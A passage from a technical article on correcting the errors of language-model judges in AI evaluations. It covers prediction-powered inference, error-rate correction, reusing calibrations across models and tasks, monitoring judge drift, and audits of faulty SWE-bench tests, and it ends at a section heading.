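On the newer Chatbot Arena votes, where error-rate correction gave intervals too wide to be useful, the intervals averaged 35 to 44 points wide with untuned PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The judges probably contributed little to this improvement, since the calibration votes alone would have given 90% intervals about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. PPI++ helped here mainly by limiting how much a weak judge widened the intervals.

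The two corrections also need different amounts of data to remove bias. Untuned PPI is unbiased with any number of tested tasks, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate is biased in small samples because it divides by an estimate of J. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, Lee and colleagues find that the calibration set needs roughly 2q/(2q − 1)² outputs before the corrected score is reliably less biased than the raw one. That is about 3 outputs when q is 90%, 30 at 60% and 110 at 55%, though a narrow interval requires many more.

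An important advantage of error-rate correction over PPI is that it still works when the evaluator chooses the mix of correct and incorrect outputs, because it doesn't use the tested sample's pass rate. If an evaluator tested 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs from model B, the average gap would be −15 points instead of −10, and PPI would estimate a solve rate of 55%. PPI++ would give about 52%, because it relies even more on the sample's pass rate. An evaluator who has tested a random sample should therefore keep all of it rather than discard passes to balance the two groups.

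The choice mostly depends on how the tested tasks were selected. If a company can build test environments for 200 of its 1,200 tasks, it should pick the 200 at random and use PPI++. If it can test only tasks that already have environments, those tasks may be easier than the rest, and the average gap measured on them may not apply to the others. Error-rate correction is then better, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both kinds of task.

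### How many tests a judge can replace

If the judge can score unlimited tasks, PPI++ with n tested tasks is as precise as tests alone with n/(1 − ρ²) tasks, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the test results. For model B, ρ is 0.53, which gives a factor of 1.4, so PPI++ with 200 tested tasks is as precise as tests alone with 280.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

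To see where the limit comes from, consider a favourable case in which a model solves 90% of its tasks and 90% of the judge's verdicts are right. If all the judge's mistakes are rejections of correct outputs, ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. Whenever the judge's accuracy equals the model's solve rate and all its mistakes are wrongful rejections, the factor is twice the solve rate, so it approaches two only for a nearly perfect model. If the mistakes in this example were instead all acceptances of incorrect outputs, the judge would accept everything and save no labels.

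The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better at a task than any available judge is at checking it. It doesn't apply where judging is much easier than solving, as in the table's first row, where the factor is about ten. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than the theoretical limit.

### Comparing two models on the same tested tasks

To compare two models, an evaluator can apply PPI++ to their difference on each task. The test difference is +1 if only the new model solves the task, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The judge's difference is defined the same way, with the judge's acceptance in place of a solved task. In this procedure, which Li calls a paired audit, the evaluator draws tasks at random, tests both models on each, and uses the judge's verdicts on the whole pool to refine the estimated difference.

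Suppose the pool has 250 tasks and the evaluator tests 80 of them. The new model solves 10 tasks that the old one fails and fails 6 that the old one solves, so it leads by 5 points. The judge gives the new model a lead of 10 points on these 80 tasks but only 8 on the whole pool, so the tested sample seems to have favoured the new model slightly. Applying a weight of 0.2 to this 2-point difference lowers the estimated lead from 5 points to 4.6.

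The audit remains valid when the judge favours one of the models, because the tests reveal this bias on the sampled tasks. But it saves little testing. Li simulated audits of 80 tasks with SWE-bench Verified patches and with AgentRewardBench, a set of web-browsing tasks where experts labelled each attempt a success or failure. The table gives the average width, in points, of the 95% interval for the gap on the pool.

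| Method | SWE-bench Verified | AgentRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or expert labels alone | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| PPI | 19.8 | 17.6 |
| PPI++ | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| Reduction from PPI++ | 5% | 13% |

Untuned PPI widened the intervals on both benchmarks. The judge's scores alone were unreliable, since their 95% intervals contained the true gap in only 80% of comparisons on SWE-bench and 77% on AgentRewardBench.

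Dividing the judged gap by a J measured in the audit was not a good alternative to PPI++. On AgentRewardBench, its typical error stayed near 6 points regardless of how many tasks the audit included, while PPI++'s typical error fell to 1.8 points at 160 tasks. Division corrects for shrinkage but not for unequal error rates.

#### Why the judge helps less with a comparison

Only tasks that one model solves and the other fails contribute to the true gap, and two versions of the same agent mostly solve and fail the same tasks. When both solve a task or both fail it, the true difference is zero, but the judge may still accept one output and reject the other, which adds noise to the comparison. If the judge makes the same mistake about both outputs, the errors cancel.

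Li's Proposition 3 expresses this as a formula. Define the gain as the factor 1/(1 − ρ²) minus one, so a gain of 0.1 means that the judge is worth 10% more labels. Then:

**gain for a comparison = gain for a single model × (1 − r)/(1 − rₑ)**

Here r is the correlation between the two models' test results across tasks, and rₑ is the correlation between the judge's errors on their outputs. The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both models, that each verdict depends only on the test result of the output being judged, and that the two models' results and the judge's errors are equally variable.

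On SWE-bench, r was 0.615. If the judge's errors on the two outputs were unrelated, the gain for a comparison would be 38% of the gain for a single model, but Li measured a median of 47%. The average factors were 1.08 for a comparison and 1.13 for a single model, so 80 tested tasks made a comparison as precise as about 87 would have without the judge. On AgentRewardBench, the factors were 1.30 and 1.64. The formula explains why comparisons gain less, but it doesn't predict the savings exactly because the judges' error rates differed between models.

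The judges were also less accurate on the tasks that decide a comparison, which are those where the two agents' outcomes differ. On AgentRewardBench, J was 0.55 on these tasks and 0.67 on tasks where the outcomes matched. Some of this difference may come from labelling errors, which can make matching outcomes look different.

In Li's simulations, choosing tasks at random and using PPI++ worked better than trying to save tests by concentrating them on tasks where the judge gives the two models different verdicts. The intervals were 14.2 points wide instead of 15.0 on SWE-bench, and 13.8 instead of 14.6 on AgentRewardBench.

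In very small audits, the usual interval is also too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty in the judge's weight, which the evaluator estimates from the same tasks. With 20 tested tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 90% of the time on both benchmarks. Li recommends a rough minimum of 40 tasks, with slightly wider intervals based on the Student t distribution.

Li also calculated how much testing a judge would save in a typical release decision, where two versions differ on 25% of a pool of 300 tasks and the new one is 5 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, an evaluator would need to test both versions on 217 tasks without a judge, or on 202 with a judge as informative as the median one on AgentRewardBench. If tests take few resources to run once the environments exist, 15 fewer tasks may not justify the extra method.

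### Methods that borrow information

PPI++ needs tests of every model under evaluation. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried to evaluate new models without labelling their output, by reusing the labels for older models. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and then judge one another's feedback. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. The judges usually accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

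The correction uses the same identity as error-rate correction, but for all models and judges at once. It has 196 judged rates, one for each model-judge pair, and 42 unknowns (14 shares of valid feedback, 14 sensitivities and 14 specificities). A regression finds the values that best reproduce the judged rates while staying close to those the experts measured. Without expert labels, the average maximum error was 15.8 points. With labels for five models, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

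This result is less impressive than it sounds. The experts labelled roughly 900 to 1,200 comments per model, so five models required about 5,000 labels. Five of the six models also had nearly the same share of valid feedback, between 92.8% and 95.4%. An evaluator who ignored the judges and guessed that each model matched the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The method also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model, which Li's results contradict for software patches.

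In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use labelled outputs from the model under evaluation to calculate 75% intervals for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. They then apply the maximum likelihood method, allowing only values within those intervals.

The bounds reduce chance error but can introduce some bias. If they exclude the judge's true error rates, the bias can persist no matter how much data the evaluator adds, so bounds are most useful when labels are scarce. Mistaken bounds matter most for specificity when the model fails often and for sensitivity when it usually succeeds.

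In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. For an evaluator with 200 labels, a 9% reduction has about the same effect as adding 20 labels. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately lowered the error by up to about 30%. Humans labeled these data, so the gains may differ for code. The theory treats the bounds as fixed in advance, but the method calculates them from the same labels used for the final estimate.

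Another option is to use several judges. Yanran Li's *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) examines whether to discard the less accurate ones. On four benchmarks where a judge chooses the better of two answers and the right choice is known, Li combined the judges' votes into a probability and adjusted it using labelled examples. Using all the judges gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate. With five judges, log loss, the standard penalty for confident mistakes, was 19% to 31% higher on three benchmarks and more than twice as high on the fourth.

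A weak judge can help if its mistakes are predictable. In a choice between two answers, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one right 70% of the time, because the evaluator can reverse its votes. Only a judge that is right exactly half the time adds nothing. This reasoning assumes judges err independently. The experiments also used half of each benchmark for calibration, which is far more than most evaluators could label. Without the final adjustment, discarding weak judges sometimes gave better results.

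Judges often miss the same errors, so adding more judges has limited value. In Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback, all 14 judges missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments. Majority voting therefore left a large error, and the best voting rule rejected a comment if as few as four judges objected.

An evaluator can use several judges with PPI++ by averaging their verdicts into one score. When Li did this with three judges on SWE-bench, the factor for comparing two versions rose from 1.08 with a single judge to 1.15. That made 80 tested tasks worth about 92 instead of 87.

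## Can a calibration be reused for another model or another kind of task?

Reusing a calibration is safe only if the judge's rate of each kind of error stays the same on the new outputs, and in most published tests the rates changed. When the new outputs came from another model, comparisons made with the reused calibration were often less accurate than those made with the raw judged scores. Fewer studies have examined reuse on another kind of task, but a judge's error rates can differ greatly between tasks.

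### Reusing one model's error rates for another

If sensitivity and specificity depended only on the judge, an evaluator could measure them once on an old model's outputs and use them to correct every later model's score without labelling any new outputs.

Suppose the evaluator measures the judge's error rates on model A's outputs and uses them to correct model B's score. The judge accepts 70% of B's outputs, so B's corrected score is (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 66.7%, compared with 60% for A. Both models solve 60% of their tasks, so the correction widens a false gap from 4 points to 6.7.

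When two models share one set of error rates, the false acceptance rate cancels out of the difference between their corrected scores, and the corrected gap is simply the judged gap divided by J. The judged gap consists of the true gap times J, plus the extra acceptances that come from treating the two models differently. Dividing both parts by J gives:

**corrected gap = true gap + model-dependent error / J**

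Here J is the old model's value, and the model-dependent error is the part of the judged gap due to those extra acceptances. Dividing by J restores the true gap to its full size, but it also enlarges the model-dependent error by the same factor. For A and B, this error grows from 4 points to 4 / 0.6 = 6.7 points.

Reuse can still help when the models' solve rates are far apart, because the shrinkage it removes from the gap is then large. If B solved 80% of its tasks, the raw gap would be 14 points and the corrected gap 23.3, which is closer to the true 20. But in this example reuse makes the gap less accurate whenever B's solve rate is between 8 points below A's and 16 points above it, and a reliable method matters most for close comparisons.

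Sharing error rates also can't change which model is ahead, since dividing by a positive J leaves the sign alone. Nor does it add much caution. Fiedler derives the variance of the corrected gap:

**variance = V / (N × J²) + (judged gap)² × [ q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J⁴**

V is the variance of the task-by-task difference between the two models' verdicts, N is the number of tasks, and the other symbols are those of the single-model formula. Uncertainty about the error rates affects only the second term, which is tiny when the judged gap is small. If there were 10,000 tasks, the two models' verdicts were unrelated, and the calibration used A's 200 outputs, the 95% interval for B's lead would run from 4.2 to 9.1 points, even though the models are equally good.

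PPI++ has the same problem. An evaluator could start from A's pass rate of 60% and adjust it for the 4-point difference between the judged rates. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, each point of difference in solve rate moves the judged rate by J points, so the weight on the adjustment has to be 1/J. The estimate for B is then 60 + 4/0.6 = 66.7%, the same as before. As Fiedler points out, PPI++ does better than error-rate correction only when it has labelled outputs from the model under evaluation.

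### A confident result in the wrong direction

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models with a true gap of 5 points. When J was 0.05 higher for one model than for the other, the 95% intervals from a shared calibration missed the true gap too often, even at moderate values of J. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared calibration was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. Intervals from PPI++ with each model's own labels contained the true gap close to 95% of the time throughout.

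The failures on real data were larger. Fiedler compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Qwen represented an existing model with labelled answers, and Gemma a new model without any. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

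| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judged scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Qwen's error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ with each model's own labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. It accepted 70% of all Gemma's answers. Correcting that rate with Qwen's error rates gave an estimated accuracy of 24% for Gemma, whose true accuracy was 77%.

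Using each model's own error rates removed the confident mistake but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the correct direction of the gap with the same number of labels as the shared calibration, but its interval also excluded the true gap. Fiedler split the questions at random only once, using a third for calibration, so an unrepresentative third may be part of the reason.

Mathematics is the more worrying case for anyone comparing models with similar scores. The two models were practically tied and the judge was reasonably accurate on both, but the shared calibration gave Qwen a significant lead.

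### Checking whether two models can share a calibration

Fiedler proposes two checks before sharing a calibration. J should be high enough for each model to give a stable correction, and the difference in J between the models should be close to zero, judged by its confidence interval.

In biology, the checks clearly showed that the two models should not share a calibration. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference, −0.46 to −0.13, excluded zero. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference, −0.25 to 0.02, included zero. An evaluator who treated that as a pass would have published the false lead. In engineering, the interval for the difference in J also included zero, but the shared calibration gave a gap of 20.8 points (12.2 to 31.9) when the true gap was 1.2 points.

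The second check can miss a judge that is more lenient toward one model, because J can stay the same. Suppose the judge accepted 95% of B's correct outputs and 35% of its incorrect ones, each 5 points more than for A. J would be 0.6 for both models, but the shared calibration would put B 8.3 points ahead even if the two were equally accurate. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. In Fiedler's engineering case, the judge's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero. In mathematics, its sensitivity was also clearly lower for Gemma, by 6 points.

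Even separate comparisons can miss a difference that matters. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the intervals for the differences in sensitivity, specificity and J on mathematics all included zero, but the shared calibration still gave a false gap of −5.7 points (−10.6 to −1.0).

The reason is sample size. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs from each of models A and B, the 0.10 difference in J would have a margin of error of 0.16, so the check would usually pass. To be sure that a change in false acceptance added no more than 2 points to the gap, the evaluator would need to measure that change to within 3 points, which takes about 1,800 incorrect outputs from each model. Getting that many from a random sample would take about 4,500 outputs per model, and at that size the tests alone would measure the gap to within 2 points.

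Fiedler therefore treats the checks as warnings, not as proof that sharing is safe. Fiedler also concedes that they offset part of the work saved by sharing, since they require labelled outputs from both models. Where executable tests exist, sharing saves little anyway, because the evaluator can run the new model on the tested tasks and measure its error rates directly.

### Reuse between successive versions of coding agents

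Li tested reuse on the 20 pairs of successive coding agents described earlier. For each pair and judge, Li measured the judge's error rates on the older version's patches and used them to correct the newer version's judged rate. Li took the older version's solve rate from the tests. The average error in the gap between versions rose from 3.8 points with the raw scores to 19.5 points with the reused calibration, and the error grew in 59 of the 60 comparisons.

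Li repeated the exercise on web-browsing and customer-service agents. The last column gives the ratio for simulated judges whose error rates are the same for every agent.

| Tasks | Average error, raw scores | Average error, reused calibration | Ratio | Ratio with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 3.8 | 19.5 | 5.20 | 1.71 |
| Web browsing (AgentRewardBench) | 4.3 | 6.7 | 1.55 | 0.85 |
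| Customer service, airline (τ-bench) | about 7 | 28 | 4.03 | – |
| Customer service, retail (τ-bench) | about 11 | 46 | 4.14 | – |

On the software issues, reuse increased the error even in simulations where the judges had the same error rates for every agent, because J was so low that the correction mostly magnified noise. None of the 200 simulations came near the observed ratio, though, so unequal error rates caused most of the increase. On the web tasks, reuse would have improved the comparisons if the error rates had been equal.

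The figure of 19.5 points is rough, but the direction of the result is much more certain. The correction gave an impossible solve rate, below 0% or above 100%, in 35% of the software comparisons, and Li replaced these values with the nearest limit. Leaving those comparisons out hardly changes the ratio. To estimate the uncertainty, Li redrew the tasks at random 2,000 times, then discarded a quarter of the draws because at least one pair had a J of zero or less, which leaves the correction undefined.

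The harm from reusing a calibration also depends on the judge. On the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 assessed before its outage, reuse raised the average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

Other attempts to correct a judge's scores have given mixed results on agents outside the calibration data. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied judges of customer-service agents on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with a language model playing the customer. Across 25 agents, the main judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by verified success. But among pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 points, the judge ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for wider gaps.

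Bodhwani and colleagues then tried to correct the judge for the type of customer, such as an anxious or a sceptical one. The correction raised the judge's rank correlation from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to fit it, but the correlation was 0.68 when they tested on a customer type left out of the fitting. A combination of four judges was no better than the best single judge, and did worse on agents left out of the fitting. These results are indirect evidence about error-rate correction, because the customer correction used human ratings and aimed to improve the ranking. They recommend using verified outcomes to check which score gaps the judge can resolve, and repeating that audit when the judge, the simulated customer or the set of candidates changes.

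*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reached a more favourable result on AgentRewardBench. It calibrated two automatic evaluators on three agents and applied the calibration to a fourth. This lowered the Brier loss, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, in all eight combinations of evaluator and left-out agent. Lowering the Brier loss is easier than estimating the gap between two agents accurately. An uncalibrated verdict counts as a probability of 0% or 100% and incurs the largest possible loss whenever it is wrong, so almost any sensible adjustment away from those extremes helps. Calibration can improve the probabilities for every agent and still leave the comparison between two agents biased.

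### Correcting for visible features of the outputs

A more ambitious approach tries to learn why the judge treats models differently. If a judge prefers long answers, for example, an evaluator could measure that preference on old models and subtract it when a new, wordier model arrives. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, developed a method of this kind, called ANCHOR, for models that people have not yet compared. It estimates human preferences, not test results, in three steps:

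1. Use people's votes between pairs of old models to give each old model a score. The larger the difference in scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring model.
2. Use the judge's verdicts on old models to estimate how strongly it responds to those score differences, and how much features such as length and formatting sway it.
3. Have the judge compare the new model with old ones, and find the score that best explains the verdicts after allowing for the features.

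The underlying equation for a judge's comparison is:

**log-odds of preferring the new model = c × (new score − old score) + feature bias**

Here c measures how strongly the judge responds to real differences. Suppose the new model is no better than the old one, but its longer answers add 0.4 to the log-odds. The judge would prefer the new model 60% of the time, and ANCHOR would treat the excess over 50% as an effect of length. A further correction accounts for estimation errors in the first two steps.

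The method replaces the assumption of equal error rates with a weaker one. The judge's verdicts must depend on quality and the measured features in the same way for old and new models, and on nothing else about the new model. The old data must also include outputs with features like the new model's, and the evaluator must be able to tell quality from bias. If better models always wrote longer answers, the evaluator could not tell from the old data whether the judge was rewarding length or quality.

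Zhou and colleagues found that, on Chatbot Arena votes, ANCHOR estimated new models' scores and positions more accurately than the methods they compared it with. They also prove that more judging cannot make up for too few human votes, because only the votes set the scale of the scores. The exception is when a new model is exactly as good as an old one. The gap between them is then zero on any scale, so more judging can keep narrowing the interval, provided the model of the judge's bias is right.

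It is uncertain whether ANCHOR would work for code. Neither Faros nor Li found a measurable feature that explained why their judges favoured some models' failed patches. If the evaluator can't measure what biases the judge, ANCHOR will count the bias as quality.

### From tested tasks to untested ones

The company with 300 tested programming tasks and 5,000 untested requests can calibrate the judge on its own model's outputs, but only on the tested tasks. The correction is valid for the requests only if the judge's error rates are the same on them as on the tested tasks.

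Suppose the judge accepts 90% of model A's correct outputs and 30% of its incorrect ones on the tested tasks, but 85% and 45% on the requests. If A solves 40% of the requests, the judge will accept 61% of them. The correction will give 52%, which is closer to the true rate than the raw score but still 12 points too high.

A comparison between two models is less affected, if the judge's rates on the requests are the same for both. In this example, J falls from 0.6 on the tested tasks to 0.4 on the requests, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6.7 points after correction, with the better model still ahead.

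That protection can fail if the judge's accuracy varies between requests. Li proves that the judged gap depends on the tasks that only one model solves. Suppose a new version gains 10 tasks in every 100 and loses 6, a true lead of 4 points. If J is 0.2 on the tasks it gains and 0.8 on those it loses, the expected judged gap is 10 × 0.2 − 6 × 0.8 = −2.8 points, so on average the judge scores the new version lower even though it treats both versions identically on every task.

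#### Why tested tasks may be unusual

Tests exist mostly where someone could say in advance what a correct result does, so tested tasks tend to have clear specifications. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified removed issues with vague descriptions, but nobody screens customers' requests that way. Vague descriptions could lead a judge to accept incorrect work or reject correct work. They contributed to wrong acceptances in Crupi and colleagues' study, but Jin and Chen found that judges can also add their own requirements where a description is vague.

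Public benchmarks also use well-known projects, so the judge may have seen the published fixes in training, unlike fixes to a company's private code. Small, self-contained fixes are easier to test than redesigns that touch many files, and probably easier to judge from the text alone.

#### Evidence on transfer between tasks

Direct evidence is scarce. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier work on judges' confidence had not tested whether an adjustment fitted on one task works on another. But studies that used one judge on several kinds of task show how much its error rates can vary. The next table gives Mistral Large's error rates when judging Qwen 2.5 7B with the same prompt on four subjects in Fiedler's study.

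| Subject | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95% | 57% | 0.52 |
| Biology | 99% | 40% | 0.38 |
| Engineering | 65% | 80% | 0.45 |
| Law | 84% | 34% | 0.18 |

J was similar for mathematics and engineering, but the judge was lenient in mathematics and strict in engineering. An evaluator who calibrated on mathematics would therefore underestimate Qwen's accuracy in engineering.

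The differences between Li's software and customer-service tasks are larger still, although the prompts differed too. GPT-6 Sol typically accepted 78% of correct patches and 40% of incorrect ones, but only 21% of successful conversations and 7% of failed ones. If an evaluator used the software error rates to correct the score of an agent that succeeds in 65% of conversations, the result would be −63%, an impossible score that shows the calibration didn't apply. The same correction with GPT-5 mini gives 31%, which is just as useless, but the evaluator couldn't tell that from the number alone.

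When a calibration is reused, rankings may hold up better than levels. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) fitted a model that predicts experts' ratings of counselling sessions from judges' scores, then applied it to a collection of sessions left out of the fitting. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings, but their range was too narrow. Sessions that experts rated 2 received an average prediction of 3.28, and those rated 5 received 3.94. Counselling is very different from code, and statistical models of this type pull predictions towards the middle by design. Still, an evaluator who needs a solve rate needs accurate levels.

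#### Task difficulty and false acceptance

If tested tasks are easier than untested ones, it would help to know how difficulty affects the judge. Li's results, mentioned earlier, differ by domain. In software, judges were less likely to accept a failed attempt at a task that other agents had solved, but in web browsing they were more likely to accept one.

The evidence for the pattern is stronger on the software tasks than on the web tasks. After Li adjusted for differences between agents and between software projects, the software pattern was about half as strong but still clear for all three judges. On the web tasks, false acceptance rose from 12% where no other agent had succeeded to 23–26% where at least one had. A similar adjustment also halved this pattern, and left it statistically clear for only 4 of the 15 evaluators. The customer-service tasks showed no detectable pattern.

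Calibrating on easy tasks makes scores on hard software tasks too high, but doing so would make scores on hard web tasks too low if the web pattern is real. An evaluator therefore can't tell from task difficulty alone which way to adjust the scores.

Evaluators can check how well a calibration transfers by using tasks with known results. The company could leave out all the tested tasks from one project, calibrate on the rest, and compare the corrected score for that project with its real solve rate. Repeating this for each project would show how far off the corrected scores typically are. If they are off by 10 points, the error on customers' requests could easily be larger, since the requests probably differ more from the tested tasks than those tasks differ from one another. Small errors would be weaker evidence that the calibration works on the requests, because this check can't cover kinds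 of tasks that have no tests. To check the calibration on those, the company needs to label a random sample of the requests.

### What a fixed labelled set can detect

Some teams check whether the judge has changed by having it periodically rescore a set of old outputs with known labels. Companies update the models behind their services, sometimes without notice, and a change in the judge can be mistaken for a change in the product being evaluated.

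*Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026, not the Li who studied coding agents) tested this kind of monitoring on chatbot answers and text summaries. The monitor compared the judge's scores with human scores on 200 labelled outputs, and the judge rescored one of these outputs for every five new items. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, average scores rose by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. The monitor detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 labelled outputs and a quarter as much rescoring, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs for each task.

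The monitor has to detect a consistent shift, because individual verdicts vary even without one. When the other Li had three judges assess the same 100 patches a second time, 9% to 14% of the verdicts changed. Repeated checking also needs a statistical test that allows for it. In runs on chatbot answers where nothing had changed, an ordinary significance test, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs. Yitao Li's sequential test, which is designed for repeated checks, did so in 3%.

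A fixed set can't reveal a change of model, because it always contains the same outputs. If the company replaces model A with model B, the judge will still accept 30% of A's old failures, so the monitor will show no change even though the judge accepts 40% of B's failures. A fixed set also can't reveal that customers have started sending different kinds of request. The table shows which changes each type of check can detect.

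| What the judge scores | Changed judge | Changed model | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old outputs with known results | Yes | No | No |
| The new model's outputs on the old tested tasks | Yes | Yes | No |
| The new model's outputs on a labelled sample of current tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second check alone can't distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the model, so it works best alongside the first. The third takes the most work because someone has to label outputs from tasks that have no tests.

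## How far can test results be trusted as the truth?

Test results are accurate enough to expose a judge's large errors, but they can't always settle a difference of a few points between models. One audit of SWE-bench Verified concluded that about 11% of the patches that passed its tests were wrong, and another put the figure at about 20%. A third audit found that at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks have faults that can make correct patches fail.

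### Two ways that tests mislead

A weak test passes wrong code because it leaves out a case that matters. One SWE-bench task is to make `PolyFit`, a function that fits a curve to x and y values, handle missing data. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that the project's test covers only data with missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch removes the missing values from x and y separately, then stops with an error if the two lists differ in length. It passes the test but fails when only x has missing values.

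A narrow test fails correct code because it requires a detail that the task never mentioned. In an example from OpenAI, the task is to make the code checker pylint show Python's type hints in its diagrams. The maintainers' fix adds a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests check its behavior.

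Tests can also cover more than the description does. In another task, the maintainers fixed three bugs in one change, and the tests check all three, but the model's instructions describe only one.

These faults have a common origin. Maintainers write tests to check one particular change, not to grade every possible solution to the same problem.

### Audits of tests that pass wrong code

The benchmark's tests have passed some wrong patches since its early days. *What's in a Benchmark* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis by Aleithan and colleagues of 251 patches from an early GPT-4 agent. About 13% were wrong but passed the tests.

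For UTBoost, GPT-4o wrote extra tests, and two of the researchers reviewed each case where an agent's patch and the maintainers' fix gave different results. They found 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks with inadequate tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 (16%) were wrong. Repairing the program that reads the test logs exposed more wrong patches, bringing the total to 169.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the maintainers changed for the fix. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the patches failed.

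They then had a model write tests to reveal differences between each patch and the maintainers' fix. About 30% of the passing patches behaved differently, but a difference isn't always an error. The team inspected 77 of these by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong. Combining both checks, they estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' solve rates by about 6 points.

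Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported the highest rate in *SWE-ABS*, where new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (20%) from the 30 leading agents. Their method first adds tests for code near the fix that the existing tests never run. A language model then writes plausible but wrong fixes, and the method adds tests to catch any that still pass.

Some of those rejections may be mistaken, because stronger tests can also be too narrow. One new test rejected 25 patches that couldn't handle a database password stored as a number. The maintainers' fix handles such passwords, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, requires only a change in how the program passes the password on. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the team inspected all 500 tasks before its main evaluation, found 53 with new tests that depended on details of the maintainers'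 fix, and revised or removed those tests.

Weak tests also matter in security work, where an attacker may try inputs that the tests don't cover. In *SecProbe* (2026), an expert reviewed 100 security patches that passed the tests and judged 8 of them incomplete.

### Audits of tests that fail correct code

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59% of the tasks: 36% had tests that were too narrow, 19% tested behaviour missing from the description, and 5% had other problems.

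The 59% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark, more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated.

A small check by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, found fewer faults. For its paper *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue. With so few issues, the true share of issues where this happens could still be as high as 19%.

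SWE-bench Pro has more of these faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 as broken (27% of all 731). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were identified as broken (34%). Another audit of the whole set, reported in the online post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

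Some other benchmarks do better. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applied one quality check to three of them, using a language model with human review. The model scored 63% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks high enough to keep, compared with 93% of SWE-bench Multilingual's and 97% of DeepSWE's. *SWE-sweep* (2026) screens out overly specific tests when it builds its tasks. In a sample of 50 tasks, at least three of the four reviewers approved the tests for every task, and all four approved them for 47.

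The faults an audit of tests can find depend on which cases it examines. Auditing passing patches reveals weak tests, which accept incorrect patches, while auditing tasks that models fail mostly reveals narrow tests, which reject correct ones. An evaluator who wants to correct for faulty tests needs both error rates, ideally from a random sample of patches.

### How wrong labels distort a calibration

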